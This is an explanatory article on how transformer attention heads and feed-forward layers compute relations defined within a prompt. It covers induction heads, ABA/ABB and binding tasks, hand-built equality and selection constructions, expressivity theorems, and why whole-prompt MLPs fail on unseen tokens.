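# How attention and feed-forward layers compute relations given in a prompt

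## Relations in a prompt and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Its input is a prompt, which it handles as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Some predictions rest on facts that training has stored in the network's weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training texts linked the two names over and over. Other predictions depend on a relation that exists only in the prompt. Take two sequences of arbitrary tokens:

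- x y x, u v
- y x x, u v

The sequence that begins "x y x" and ends "u v" should continue with u, because its third token repeats its first. The one that begins "y x x" and ends "u v" should continue with v, because its third token repeats its second. Researchers write these rules as ABA and ABB. The two prompts contain the same tokens and both have x in third place, so the answer depends on which tokens match, not on any single token. This is a prompt-defined relation, which means that the prompt establishes it and it can't be read from one token or looked up in the weights.

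Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, similarly distinguish in-context learning, where a model picks up a new association from its input, from in-weights learning, where training stores the association in the weights. The distinction is not perfect, since the weights must still contain some general procedure for comparing tokens, but they cannot contain the answer to every prompt. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, draw four new, different tokens for each prompt, from vocabularies of up to 10,000 tokens in most of their experiments. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> distinct prompts, while the largest training sets in the study hold 5 million.

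A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, and only the attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. But the evidence does not show a clean split in which attention computes the relations and the feed-forward layers do something else, such as storing facts.

### The test tasks

Experimenters mostly use small artificial tasks in which the meaning of the tokens doesn't help. One is the ABA/ABB task. The psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar rules in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the task to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and a third missing its last token, with all tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. The model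 completed 95% of the prompts correctly. Li and Webb train small networks from scratch on a shorter version, with one complete example and no separator before the unfinished one.

In the simpler same-different task, the prompt contains two tokens, and the model must answer "same" if they are identical and "different" if they are not. The test is informative only with tokens that did not appear in the training pairs, since a model can easily memorise a small set of pairs.

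In the entity-attribute binding task, the prompt lists pairs of entities and attributes, then repeats one of the entities. Li and Webb give the example "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which should be continued with "tall". The answer depends on two relations. The final "Bob" is identical to the earlier "Bob", and the earlier "Bob" comes directly before "tall". In the actual experiments, the entities and attributes are arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the network can't predict the answer from what it has learned about any particular token.

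### The layers

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. In the classic design it then adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. For the token $x_i$ at position $i$:

$$z_i = E(x_i) + P(i)$$

This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, the 2019 model whose dimensions Li and Webb borrow for their transformers. From here on, every position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each attention and feed-forward layer adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but whatever one layer adds is available to all later layers. Because the vector has so many dimensions, different pieces of information can lie in different directions. For example, the vector at the third position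 can hold both the identity of the token there and something about the token before it.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head scores earlier positions against the current one and copies a weighted mix of their contents to it. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Each position supplies a query, a key and a value, which are three different linear functions of its residual stream:

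$$q_i = W_Q z_i, \qquad k_j = W_K z_j, \qquad v_j = W_V z_j$$

The query-key score compares position $i$ with position $j$, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(z)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

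Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax has almost no gradient. The sums stop at position $i$ because a language model must predict each token without using the tokens after it.

The exponential concentrates the weight on high-scoring positions. If a head at the third position of "x y x" gives a score of 4 to the first position and 0 to the other two, the first position receives 96% of the weight. Matching identical tokens would not be enough to produce these scores, because the third token also matches itself. The head must also use information about position to give its own position a low score.

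Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information moves. The query-key score multiplies the vectors of two positions together, which makes it a natural way to test whether two tokens are alike.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), is a small two-step network:

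$$\mathrm{FF}(z_i) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Only the vector at position $i$ appears in the formula. Vaswani and colleagues write that the network applies "to each position separately and identically": the weights are the same at the third position as at the fifth, and neither position has access to the other. The whole transformer layer, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, is then

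$$c_i = z_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(z)_i, \qquad z_i' = c_i + \mathrm{FF}(c_i)$$

The inner vector of a feed-forward layer is typically four times as long as the residual stream vector, so feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Without attention, the vector at the last position of "x y x, u v" depends only on v and its place in the sequence, no matter how many feed-forward layers are stacked. The vector is therefore the same for "y x x, u v", where the right answer is different. Once a head has copied something from another position, the feed-forward layer at the receiving position gets it as part of its input. The formulas allow a head to copy the first token's embedding to the third position, and the feed-forward layer there to compare the two tokens. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit recipes for feed-forward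 layers that compute any Boolean function of their inputs, choose between two numbers on a condition, or approximate a product.

The name "MLP" causes some confusion because researchers use it both for the feed-forward layers in a transformer and for a network without attention that takes all the token embeddings joined into one long vector. Li and Webb train this second kind of network, a whole-prompt MLP, on the ABA/ABB and binding tasks. Its first layer receives every token, whereas a transformer's feed-forward layers process each position separately. Results about the whole-prompt MLP are therefore weak evidence of what those feed-forward layers can do.

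### An induction head, step by step

The best-understood mechanism for computing a relation given in a prompt is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so given "A B ... A", it predicts B. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

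1. At the position of B, the previous-token head attends one place back, to A. It copies A's content into the residual stream at B, in directions that B's own embedding leaves free. The vector at B now carries a tag as well: the token before this one was A.
2. At the final A, the induction head forms its query from the embedding of A. Its keys come from the tags, not from the tokens' own embeddings. The query-key score is therefore highest at B, the position whose tag contains A.
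3. The induction head's values carry the tokens' own identities, so it copies B to the final position. The output layer converts this into a high probability for B.

The previous-token head in effect shifts the keys by one place. Muşat and colleagues explain that one attention layer is not enough for this because the vectors at B and at the final A initially share no information, so no score between them could single B out. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, on lists of items and labels, and inspected the weights directly. In the trained network, the first layer attends to the previous position, the second attends to whichever position has received the matching item, and the output layer reproduces the label found there. Their network had no feed-forward layers, which they call "neither necessary nor useful" for the task.

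Elhage and colleagues also tested their induction heads on a string of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, although statistics from ordinary text could not have helped. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on the repetition itself, but it comes from very small models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, which have more layers and include feed-forward layers, but the core principle stays the same.

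An induction head can compute some prompt-defined relations but not others. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", copying what followed the earlier Bob gives "tall", so a plain induction head solves the binding task in this layout. It fails in "x y x, u v" because the last token, v, has not occurred before. The unfinished example, "u v", shares only the roles of its tokens with the complete one, "x y x", so a network that solves the task needs some way to match roles.

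### Four jobs

"Computing a relation" covers at least four jobs, which different parts of a network may do.

| Job | Induction head on "A B ... A" | ABA/ABB task on "x y x, u v" |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tokens | The query-key score between the final A and the tag at B | Checking the third token against the first and the second |
| Moving information between positions | Copying A to B, and later B to the end | Carrying the outcome from the third position to the last |
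| Representing the result | The tag that ties B to A | A state that stands for ABA whatever x and y happen to be |
| Applying it to produce an answer | Raising the probability of B | Choosing u over v |

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, but either attention or feed-forward layers can do the other jobs. A single head can compare two tokens without passing on a useful result. Suppose a head at the third position finds the matching token and copies it. It copies x in both "x y x" and "y x x", so its output is the same under both rules. To distinguish them, the head has to pass on where the match was. Yang and colleagues proposed that certain early heads in Llama3-70B do this, with queries and keys comparing the tokens and values carrying a token's position within its example instead of its identity.

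Transformers can likewise infer a rule in similar ways but apply it differently. Li and Webb found that their small transformers infer the rule with heads much like the early ones in Llama3-70B, but choose the answer by a different mechanism. The same-different task hardly tests how a network applies a rule, because the answers are two fixed words and the network never has to pick a token out of the prompt. Success on that task therefore does not imply success on ABA/ABB.

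Studies of whether attention or the feed-forward layers compute a relation disagree partly because they may test different functions of these components. Their interventions also differ. Ablation removes or replaces a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt, and measures how the answer changes.

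*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three language models by setting their outputs to zero, then tested the models on predicting synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm to any of the models. The result shows that these models need their induction heads for the task, but not whether they need them for comparing, moving, or both.

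Patching can show more specifically what a head does. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) takes a head's output from a donor prompt and writes it into another run at the same stage of the task. One control uses a donor prompt with the same rule but entirely different tokens. If the patch still works, the head cannot be passing on the identity of the tokens, so the experiment bears on how the model represents the rule. However, the layers above the patch still compute with the altered vector, and a later feed-forward layer may help produce the answer.

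Muşat and colleagues trained a transformer without feed-forward layers, and it still formed a working induction head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the strongest induction head from Pythia-70m, a small open language model, lowered its score on a copying task by 1.41, while removing the whole feed-forward layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. These findings are compatible because a network can learn to compare and move tokens without feed-forward layers, but one trained with them may depend on them to prepare the heads' inputs or to turn a copied token into a confident answer. Removing an entire layer is also a larger change than removing one head, whose work other induction heads may partly take over.

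The balance between attention and feed-forward layers can shift within one task. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports patching experiments on small transformers that do addition. At most output positions, patching attention changed the predicted digit more often than patching the feed-forward layer did. At the hundreds digit, patching the feed-forward layer changed the prediction more often in three of the four architectures.

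## What proofs say attention and feed-forward layers can compute

A proof can cover every network of a given design, whatever its weights, whereas an experiment shows what one trained network does. The proofs show that feed-forward layers cannot compute relations given in a prompt unless some other part of the network moves information between positions. When information can move between positions, attention and feed-forward layers can each compute much of what the other computes.

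### Without attention

Take a transformer and delete its attention layers. The vector at position $i$ starts as $z_i^{(0)} = E(x_i) + P(i)$, and each layer then computes

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = z_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FF}^{(\ell)}\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The starting vector depends only on the token and its position. If $z_i^{(\ell)}$ depends only on these, so does $z_i^{(\ell+1)}$, because the formula has no other inputs. The same therefore holds at every layer.

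The network therefore makes the same prediction for "x y x, u v" and "y x x, u v". If it assigns probabilities $p_u$ and $p_v$ to the candidate answers u and v, its average probability of answering correctly across the two prompts is $(p_u + p_v)/2$, which cannot exceed 50%. If it outputs its most likely token, it gets at most one of the two prompts right. It can reach 50% by always repeating the last token, which is correct for every ABB prompt and wrong for every ABA prompt.

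Neither extra width nor extra layers help, because the argument in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) holds even if each MLP layer can compute any function of the vector at its position.

The network lacks a route between positions, and attention is only one way to provide it. MLP-Mixer, a design from 2021, mixes positions with a learned matrix that is the same for every input. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that MLP-Mixer learned a synthetic task about linear maps roughly ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse than the transformer on a task about cellular automata, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately at each position. An MLP that takes the whole prompt as input also avoids the 50% limit, but a theorem shows that such networks,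 when trained by gradient descent, fail on symbols absent from their training data.

### Two ways to test equality

Suppose the prompt consists of a start token and two ordinary tokens, and the network must output 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they differ. One solution does the comparison in the query-key score. Place a vocabulary of twelve tokens around a clock face, so that the token at hour $t$ has the angle $\theta_t = 30° \times t$ and the embedding $(\cos\theta_t, \sin\theta_t)$. Let queries and keys both be copies of the embedding, scaled so that the score is

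$$s = 100\,(\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b) = 100\cos(\theta_a - \theta_b)$$

The score is 100 if the tokens match and at most 86.6 if they don't. Two further adjustments make this work. To keep the second token from matching itself, a positional term subtracts 100 from the score at its own position. And the attention weights must add up to one, so without another option nearly all the weight would go to the first token even when it was merely a neighbour on the clock. The start token provides that option, with a fixed score of 93. If ordinary tokens have the value 1 and the start token has the value 0, the head's output equals the weight on the first token:

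| Tokens | Score of first token | Score of start token | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 100 | 93 | 0.999 |
| 3 and 4 | 86.6 | 93 | 0.002 |
| 3 and 9 | −100 | 93 | 0.000 |

With 10,000 tokens spaced around a clock face, the scores of a match and a near miss would differ by only one part in five million. More dimensions widen the gap. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that $k$ tokens can be represented by vectors of +1s and −1s in $6\log_2 k$ dimensions so that the inner product of any two different vectors is at most $4.5\log_2 k$. For 10,000 tokens, that means about 80 dimensions, with a score of about 80 for a match and at most about 60 for anything else. A start token with a score of 70 comfortably separates the two cases. One rule for comparing vectors covers the whole vocabulary, so the head needs no list of matching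 pairs.

The other solution leaves the comparison to a feed-forward layer. A head at the second token attends one place back, whatever the tokens are, and copies the first token into spare directions of the residual stream. The vector at the second position now contains both tokens. If $a$ and $b$ are their numbers in the vocabulary, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, two hidden units can compute

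$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) = |a-b|$$

For tokens 7 and 4 this gives 3 + 0 = 3, for tokens 4 and 7 it gives 0 + 3 = 3, and for tokens 7 and 7 it gives 0. With three units, the layer can output a yes or no instead. If $d = a - b$, the sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(d+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d-1)$ is 1 when $d$ is 0 and 0 for every other integer. The two-unit test also works on the 80-dimensional vectors if the layer applies it to each coordinate and adds the results. The total is 0 for equal tokens and at least about 20 for different ones.

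Both networks give the same answers, so measuring accuracy could not distinguish them, and removing the head breaks both. They differ in their attention weights, which change with the tokens in the clock network but are the same for every prompt in the copying network, where attention only moves information.

### Two ways to select an answer

The same freedom exists at the last step, where the network must choose among candidate answers. Ravfogel and colleagues study a transformer that stores facts about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Given a subject and a relation, such as a person and "birthplace", it must produce the right attribute. The facts are in the embeddings rather than the prompt, but the selection problem is similar. Each subject's embedding is a stack of $R$ blocks of +1s and −1s, one for each answer, and the relation's embedding contains its number $j$.

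In one construction, attention is uniform. It adds the two embeddings together at the last position, without any selection. An MLP then computes a gate for each block $\ell$:

$$f_\ell(j) = 2\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell - j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(j - \ell)\big)$$

This step uses the zero test again. The gate $f_\ell(j)$ is 0 for the block that the prompt asks about and at least 2 for the others. The MLP passes each entry $v$ of block $\ell$ through $\mathrm{ReLU}(v - f_\ell(j)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v - f_\ell(j))$. If the gate is 0, the result is $v$. If the gate is 2 or more, both terms are zero because $v$ is always +1 or −1. For example, if $j$ is 2, the second block is unchanged and the first and third become zero.

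The other construction has no MLP. It uses $R$ attention heads, one for each relation, and head $j$ copies only block $j$. Its query-key score compares the relation in the prompt with the head's relation. If they match, the relation token attends to the subject and collects the block. Otherwise the relation token attends to itself, where the blocks are all zero, so it serves the same purpose as the start token in the clock network. The two constructions need nearly the same embedding dimension, $6R\log_2 N + 1$ with the MLP and $6\log_2 R$ more without it. Ravfogel and colleagues also give an attention-only version with two heads per layer, in which each layer after the first eliminates half of the remaining blocks.

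The MLP gate would also work for the ABA/ABB task. If heads copied u, v and a rule number (1 for ABA, 2 for ABB) to the last position, the gate could let through u for ABA and v for ABB.

### Feed-forward neurons as attention heads

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, go further and convert any feed-forward layer with a suitable activation function into attention heads. Their construction relies on the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, a smooth relative of ReLU, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. They add one constant "bias" token to the prompt and restrict each head so that a token can attend only to itself and to the bias token. If $x$ is the input to a hidden neuron, the matching head gives the token itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-x$. The softmax turns these into the weights $\sigma(x)$ and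 $\sigma(-x)$. The token's own value is $x$ and the bias token's is 0, so the head outputs

$$\sigma(x)\cdot x + \sigma(-x)\cdot 0 = \mathrm{SiLU}(x)$$

For $x = 2$, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the output is 1.76; for $x = -2$, the output is −0.24. The value and output matrices then write the result into the residual stream, as the neuron's outgoing weights would. The conversion is exact for SiLU and a close approximation for ReLU and GELU, another common activation function.

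The conversion is impractical because it takes one attention head for each hidden neuron. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, and the conversion would add 49,152 to each. The restriction on where tokens may attend is also unusual. Huben and Morris show that ordinary heads can imitate it through their weights, but for GPT-2 this requires adding terms of over a billion to the attention scores. Still, the proof makes it hard to claim in general that a certain computation needs feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers can't replace heads that move information between tokens. The heads in the proof never move anything from one ordinary token to another, so they do only what a feed-forward layer could do.

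### Fetching from a long prompt

Sanford and colleagues measure how large a network must be to perform a task called sparse averaging. The prompt has $N$ items, and item $i$ contains a list of $q$ positions and a data vector $z_i$ with $d'$ entries. At each position $i$, the network must output the average of the data vectors at the positions listed in item $i$. For example, if item 5 lists positions 1 and 3, the output at position 5 is $(z_1 + z_3)/2$. When $q = 1$, the network only has to fetch the data vector at the one position listed.

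A single attention head, with an MLP to prepare its inputs, can do this to any desired accuracy if its embedding dimension $m$ is at least on the order of $d' + q\log N$, which grows only logarithmically with the prompt length $N$. The keys are fixed vectors that stand for positions, and each query has a high inner product with only the keys of the $q$ listed positions. The dependence on $q$ is close to the best possible, because a single head with $p$ bits of precision per number fails when $mp$ is below a constant times $q$.

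For a fully connected network that receives the whole prompt as one long vector, Sanford and colleagues prove that the first layer must have a width of at least $Nd'/2$, no matter what the later layers compute. A narrower first layer maps some pairs of prompts with different correct outputs to the same vector, so the later layers cannot distinguish them. With $N = 1{,}000$ items, $d' = 64$ data entries per item and $q = 2$, the width must be at least 32,000. Each item has 67 entries in total, so a dense first layer would contain more than 2 billion weights. Recurrent networks, which read a prompt one item at a time, need at least $(N-1)/2$ bits of memory even when $q$ and $d'$ are both 1.

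This is strong evidence that attention is the more efficient way to fetch items from long prompts. But the widths aren't quite comparable, because a transformer keeps $m$ numbers at each of its $N$ positions. Its advantage is that all positions share the same weights. The bound also has little bearing on the ABA/ABB task, which has five tokens and one answer, so if a whole-prompt MLP fails there, this theorem is not the reason.

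### Pairs and triples

Two other tasks from Sanford and colleagues test what attention can compare. In Match2, each token is a whole number, and the output at a position is 1 if the number there and another number in the prompt add up to a multiple of $M$, and 0 otherwise. With $M = 10$ and the prompt 3, 7, 4, 1, the output is 1, 1, 0, 0, because only 3 and 7 add up to 10. In Match3, the output is 1 if the number there and two others add up to a multiple of $M$. With the same $M$ and the prompt 1, 2, 7, 5, the output is 1, 1, 1, 0, because 1 + 2 + 7 = 10.

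A single head with an embedding dimension of 3 solves Match2 for prompts of any length, provided that the numerical precision grows with $\log M$. The construction is the clock again with one sign reversed, so that the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = c\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(x_i + x_j)}{M}\right)$$

This reaches its maximum $c$ exactly when $x_i + x_j$ is a multiple of $M$. A blank token also scores $c$, so it receives most of the attention when there is no match. The head's output is at most 1/6 without a match and at least 1/3 with one, and two ReLU units convert it to 0 or 1. So even this construction, which is meant to show the strength of attention, needs one MLP to compute the sines and cosines and another to convert the head's output.

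By contrast, one layer with $H$ heads cannot compute Match3 if $mpH$ is below a constant times $N/\log\log N$, even with arbitrarily powerful MLPs. The product of the number of heads, their dimension and their precision must therefore grow almost in proportion to the prompt's length.

The reason lies in the form of the softmax. Suppose the first token is 0, so the output at its position depends on whether two other tokens cancel, and suppose that one of these must come from the left half of the remaining prompt and the other from the right half. A head at the first position computes

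$$\frac{\sum_{\text{left}} e^{s_{1j}} v_j + \sum_{\text{right}} e^{s_{1j}} v_j}{\sum_{\text{left}} e^{s_{1j}} + \sum_{\text{right}} e^{s_{1j}}}$$

Each term depends only on the first token and one other token. All the head's information about the left half is therefore contained in two sums, which take up about $mp$ bits regardless of the number of tokens. But determining whether any token on the left has a partner on the right can take one bit for every token on the left, according to a 1979 result by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Match2 avoids this bottleneck because one member of the pair is the current token. The head compares that token's query with every other position, and a match at one position can be detected independently of the rest.

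Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, show that the limits on a single layer hold even with unlimited numerical precision. Their version of the theorem also includes the size of the output MLP, so the embedding dimension, the number of heads or the MLP must grow with the prompt.

How much this matters for real models is less clear. The theorem hardly constrains a GPT-3 layer, which has 96 heads of dimension 128. This makes $mH$ equal to 12,288 even before counting the bits of precision, while the model's longest prompt is 2,048 tokens. The theorem also applies only to a single layer. The hard prompts in the proof become easy with two layers of one head each, since the first can test pairs and the second can check whether any test succeeded. Sanford and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that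 Match3 in general stays hard for deeper transformers.

Some experiments support the conjecture. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) trained several architectures on a version of Match3 and found that standard attention consistently performed worse than designs that process three tokens jointly, even as depth and training data increased. One such design is third-order attention, in which each position scores every pair of other positions. This lets a single head of dimension 5 solve Match3, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens requires a billion scores instead of a million. Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose Strassen attention, which requires less computation than third-order attention and also outperformed standard attention in their experiments.

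Most relations between three tokens in language are probably easier than Match3, because the prompt contains hints about where the related tokens are. If a token's two partners are always adjacent, one layer can add neighbouring tokens together and the next can run Match2 on the sums. If all three tokens lie within a short window, a single head can gather the window at one position, and an MLP can do the whole comparison by checking every triple in it.

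The tasks in the interpretability literature, including ABA/ABB and binding, mostly break down into pairwise relations, and these theorems don't rule out solving them with a small transformer that has a few layers.

### Where feed-forward layers are needed

Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, study prompts that contain examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$ of an unknown function and a new input $x_{\text{query}}$, for which the network must predict $y$. They prove that a network with only linear self-attention layers (attention without the softmax) and no feed-forward layers cannot achieve a lower expected squared error than the best linear predictor, however many layers it has.

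This is because the examples do not attend to the new input, so each layer multiplies the input's vector by a matrix that depends only on the examples. The result of these multiplications is still linear in $x_{\text{query}}$. If the function is $y = x^2$ and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the best linear predictor always predicts 1 and has an expected squared error of 2. Even a network with a hundred layers of linear attention cannot get a lower error than this.

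Adding one feed-forward layer before the attention layer lets linear attention fit quadratic functions of $x$ from the examples. Sun and colleagues use a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry and can therefore produce every square and product of the coordinates of $x$. Linear attention can then fit a quadratic function because it is linear in these features. With $d$ coordinates and $n$ examples, the expected squared error is $\big((d+2)(d+1)+d\big)/2n$, or about 0.02 for 5 coordinates and 1,000 examples.

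The theorem proved by Sun and colleagues (2026) shows that a network needs a nonlinear step somewhere. The abstract of the published version goes further than the proof by calling the limit "a hard expressivity barrier for attention-only models". Attention already includes a nonlinear step, the softmax, which Huben and Morris's heads use to reproduce an activation function. In ordinary transformers, the feed-forward layers are the obvious place for the nonlinear step, but not the only possible one.

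*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes a more specific role for the feed-forward layer in an induction head. An ordinary induction head matches one token, but here the network must find earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens and use what followed them to predict the next token. The data come from a Markov chain of order $k$, a random process in which the next token depends only on the previous $k$.

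When $k = 2$, the prompt "A B C ... D A B" should continue with C. The final attention layer has to compare a summary of the two tokens before C with a summary of the last two tokens of the prompt. To preserve the order of the tokens, each summary gives the older one a weight of 0.75 and the newer one 0.25. Each position needs one summary that includes its own token and another that stops just before it. An earlier construction computed these two summaries in successive attention layers, and another uses two heads in the same layer.

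The two-layer construction with one head per layer computes only the summary that stops short. At the final B this is 0.75 D + 0.25 A. The feed-forward layer then builds the missing summary:

1. It isolates the oldest token, D, whose weight is always well above half, with a bias and a ReLU that remove everything smaller. Layer normalisation restores the scale.
2. It subtracts D's share from the summary, which leaves 0.25 A.
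3. It adds the current token with the next lower weight and rescales the result to 0.75 A + 0.25 B.

This equals the summary stored at C, so the second attention layer attends there and copies C. The method works for any $k$. The feed-forward layer replaces an attention head by computing what that head would have gathered. This works only because the remaining head has already brought the older tokens to the right position. The feed-forward layer is necessary in this design, but a network with one more head would not need it for that purpose.

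### What a construction leaves open

All these constructions set the weights by hand. They prove that a solution exists, but training may find a different one or none. *What One Cannot, Two Can* acknowledges this. Its proof that gradient descent reaches a working induction head covers only $k = 1$, in a simplified network whose feed-forward layer is correct from the start.

A construction also doesn't show how trained networks divide the work between attention and feed-forward layers, because whoever designed the weights chose the division. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) builds transformers in which attention takes maxima and the feed-forward layers apply only linear maps with an added constant, and it presents these as the distinct roles of the two components. In the copying network for equality, by contrast, attention is a fixed lookup and the feed-forward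 layer supplies the nonlinearity.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether training produces a solution like their MLP construction. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, then froze the MLP, replaced all the facts and rebuilt the subject embeddings to encode the new ones. The frozen MLP still selected many of the right answers, so it had learned a general way to select answers rather than a list of facts. This is good evidence that training can find such a solution, but weaker evidence that training tends to find it rather than the attention-only version, because the main experiments fixed attention to be uniform, though learned attention gave similar results.

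Huben and Morris left open whether an attention-only transformer could compete in practice. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) trained language models without feed-forward layers. At the same depth, removing these layers raised the validation loss by 0.47 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by more than a third. The loss rose most on tokens that the context does little to predict, where the model has to rely on stored knowledge. This fits the idea that attention alone can learn many of the relations in a prompt, but a loss averaged over ordinary text does not test any particular relation.

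## Whether a network without attention can learn relations from the whole prompt

A whole-prompt MLP has no attention, but its first layer receives every token of the prompt at once. If $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ are the vectors of the $k$ tokens, the first hidden layer is

$$h = \max\big(0,\; W^{(1)} z_1 + W^{(2)} z_2 + \cdots + W^{(k)} z_k + b\big)$$

When a network without attention receives the whole prompt as input, every hidden unit can combine tokens from different positions. Success on the ABA/ABB task would therefore not contradict the 50% limit, which applies to layers that process each position separately.

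It is an open question whether training finds a solution that works for tokens in general. The network has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about a token in the first position does not automatically carry over to the third. A transformer, by contrast, uses the same query and key matrices at every position.

### Template tasks and unseen tokens

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) makes the main theoretical case against MLPs. It studies template tasks, in which the network must give the label of whichever template the prompt matches. A template is a string with wildcards, written as Greek letters, and each wildcard stands for a different token. The template "ααβST" matches "QQRST" but not "QQQST", where α and β would be the same token, or "QQSST", where β would be a token that the template already contains. In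 the same-different task, αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. The test prompts contain only tokens that never occurred in training.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a trained MLP fails on such tasks if its input is one-hot, meaning each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, and the training prompts contain only A and B. The prompt "CD" then enters the network as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

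1. During training, the inputs for C and D are always 0. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights attached to C and D keep their random starting values.
2. At test time, "CC" switches on the input for C in first place and the input for C in second place. "CD" switches on C in first place and D in second place. The weights for C and D in second place are independent draws from the same distribution, and nothing that the network has learned depends on them.
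3. Exchanging these two sets of weights turns the network's response to one prompt into its response to the other, and both arrangements are equally probable. Averaged over random starting weights, the output is therefore the same for "CC" and "CD".

The correct outputs are +1 and −1, so a shared average must be wrong for at least one prompt, with an expected squared error of at least 1. The proof covers MLPs of any depth and training sets of any size, and it holds for both plain gradient descent and Adam, a standard training algorithm. Weights that solve the task exist, but training does not find them because one-hot input does not indicate that a C in first place and a C in second place are the same token.

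For transformers the result is positive. The central object in the proof is the token-match matrix $XX^\top$, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if positions $i$ and $j$ contain the same token, and a 0 otherwise. For the two rules of the ABA/ABB task it is

$$\text{ABA}: \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{ABB}: \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is the same whichever tokens fill the roles, and attention has access to it because the query-key score multiplies the vectors of two positions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider a very wide one-layer transformer in which all weights except those of the final layer keep their random starting values. They prove that with $n$ training prompts its error on unseen tokens is, with high probability, at most

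$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the task, $\delta$ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept, and $\rho$ measures the diversity of the data. If every prompt draws two tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 1,000, any given token appears with probability 1/500 and $\rho$ is 500. The error vanishes only if both $n$ and $\rho$ grow, so the transformer also needs many different tokens in training.

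Based on the proof, Boix-Adserà and colleagues made a small change to the architecture, replacing the product of the key and query matrices, $W_K W_Q^\top$, with $W_K W_Q^\top + aI$, where $a$ is a single trainable number for each head. This adds $a$ times the inner product of two positions' vectors to their score, which gives the head a built-in test for whether the vectors are equal. The change reduced the training data needed on several template tasks by about a factor of ten.

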